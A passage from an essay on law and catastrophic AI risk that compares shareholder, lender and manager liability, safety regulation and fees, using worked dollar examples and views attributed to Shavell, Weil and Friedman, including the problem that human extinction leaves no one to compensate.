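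Unlimited liability for shareholders could make much more money available to cover losses, especially where the owners include companies as large as Amazon and Google. But rich investors would have a reason to sell to investors who are abroad or have little to lose. Some oil shippers planned a similar step, moving their tankers into small companies. Courts would also struggle to collect from millions of small shareholders, who have no say in safety. Applying the rule only to investors with large stakes would avoid that difficulty, though it might lead them to hold smaller stakes and monitor the company less closely.

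Lenders and suppliers can refuse to deal with a dangerous developer, so making them bear some of the loss might be useful. The mildest way to do this would be to pay victims before other creditors. In the earlier example of a disaster that destroyed Anthropic's business, suppliers' claims left victims with only about $24 billion of their $100 billion. If victims had ranked first, the company's $237 billion of cash would have paid them in full. Suppliers would probably respond by charging more or asking for payment in advance. Some might inspect the developer's safeguards, but a company that rents out computers has no particular skill at that.

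Making managers personally liable gives the people who make the decisions a reason to be careful, which may matter when a rich company takes risks its shareholders would not want. But the expected loss is small. A chief executive with $50 million to lose and a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe would expect to lose $50,000 a year, far less than the job might pay for reaching a new capability first. The company's liability insurance for its directors could cover even that. The threat of prison doesn't depend on a manager's wealth, but courts should impose it only for serious misconduct, such as hiding a failed test, because sensible people might avoid the job if they could be imprisoned for accidents that care could not have prevented.

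### Safety rules

A regulator can require a precaution before anything goes wrong, even if the developer owns little. It can also punish a breach while the developer can still pay. Suppose a developer skips a required precaution that would halve the risk of the $1 trillion catastrophe. If inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing, a $1 billion fine costs the developer $500 million on average, which equals the harm that the precaution would prevent. Fines become much less practical when the developer has a lot to gain from skipping the precaution. In the earlier example, six months of testing cost the developer $50 billion in lost prospects, so the fine would have to exceed $100 billion. It would be simpler to forbid the release until the tests were complete.

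In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell argued that governments should generally combine safety rules with liability. A regulator usually can't tell exactly how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them. Liability adjusts to the harm each firm might do, but works poorly when firms can't pay or expect to escape a lawsuit.

The accident curve from the earlier worked example shows why the two work well together. One developer could do $100 billion of harm and can pay for all of it, while another could do $20 billion of harm but has only $5 billion to pay for it. The best yearly spending on care is $300 million for the first and $139 million for the second, but the regulator can't tell which developer is which.

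| Policy | First developer spends | Second developer spends |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $300 million | nothing |
| One standard alone, set for the average danger | $248 million | $248 million |
| Liability and a minimum of $139 million | $300 million | $139 million |

With liability in place, the regulator can set a lower minimum because the threat of damages leads the more dangerous developer to spend more than the minimum. But this depends on that developer being able to pay. If it too had only $5 billion, it would spend just the $139 million minimum. For catastrophes that exceed every developer's assets, the minimum therefore has to be much closer to what the regulator would require without liability.

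Weil (2024) objects in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that nobody yet knows which rules would make advanced AI safe. He disagrees with three scholars who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He thinks a regulator has the harder task because it must know both how large a risk is and what to do about it, while liability leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know more. Friedman adds that rules quickly become outdated. A rule that applied only above a certain model size could miss a smaller model with a better design.

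This is a good argument against detailed technical standards, but it is weaker against rules that make developers find out more. A regulator can require secure test environments, reports of near misses and access for independent inspectors without knowing how to align a model. Those reports would also give courts and insurers evidence they now lack. Weil himself accepts that some rules may be worthwhile, as long as the law makes clear that obeying them doesn't protect a developer from being sued.

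### Human extinction

If an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to claim compensation or pay it. Bonds, insurance policies, promises from rival developers and claims on shareholders would all be worthless. Trout observes that governments are also judgment-proof against extinction. The people who run a developer would die with everyone else, so they have a strong personal reason to avoid extinction, but that reason doesn't reflect the loss of eight billion other lives.

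Weil describes a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the lives of everyone now alive are worth about $80,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion, more than the company's expected gain of $50 billion. But if the company is worth $1.8 trillion, its expected loss of its own value is only $1.8 million.

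Extra damages for smaller accidents could still discourage this bet, because the company would pay them while everyone was alive. For a company with $100 billion available, this would work only if it had at least an 80% chance of causing a related smaller accident first. If the risk of extinction were one in 100,000, the extra damages would have to average $800 billion, which the company couldn't pay however many smaller accidents came first.

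A government fee would also create an incentive, since the developer pays it before training the model. A very rich developer might go ahead with a fee of $80 billion, but almost none would at $800 billion, so a fee that high would amount to a ban. That would be the right outcome if the estimate were correct, but whether the project happened would depend on a tenfold disagreement among experts. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%. That figure is for AI as a whole, not for a single model, but no developer could pay a fee based on anything close to it.

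Under safety rules, a regulator can stop a training run, demand better containment or refuse permission to release a model. Nobody has to put a price on extinction or pay for it. The regulator still has to decide how much risk to accept, and it has to do so before an accident can show whether it chose correctly.
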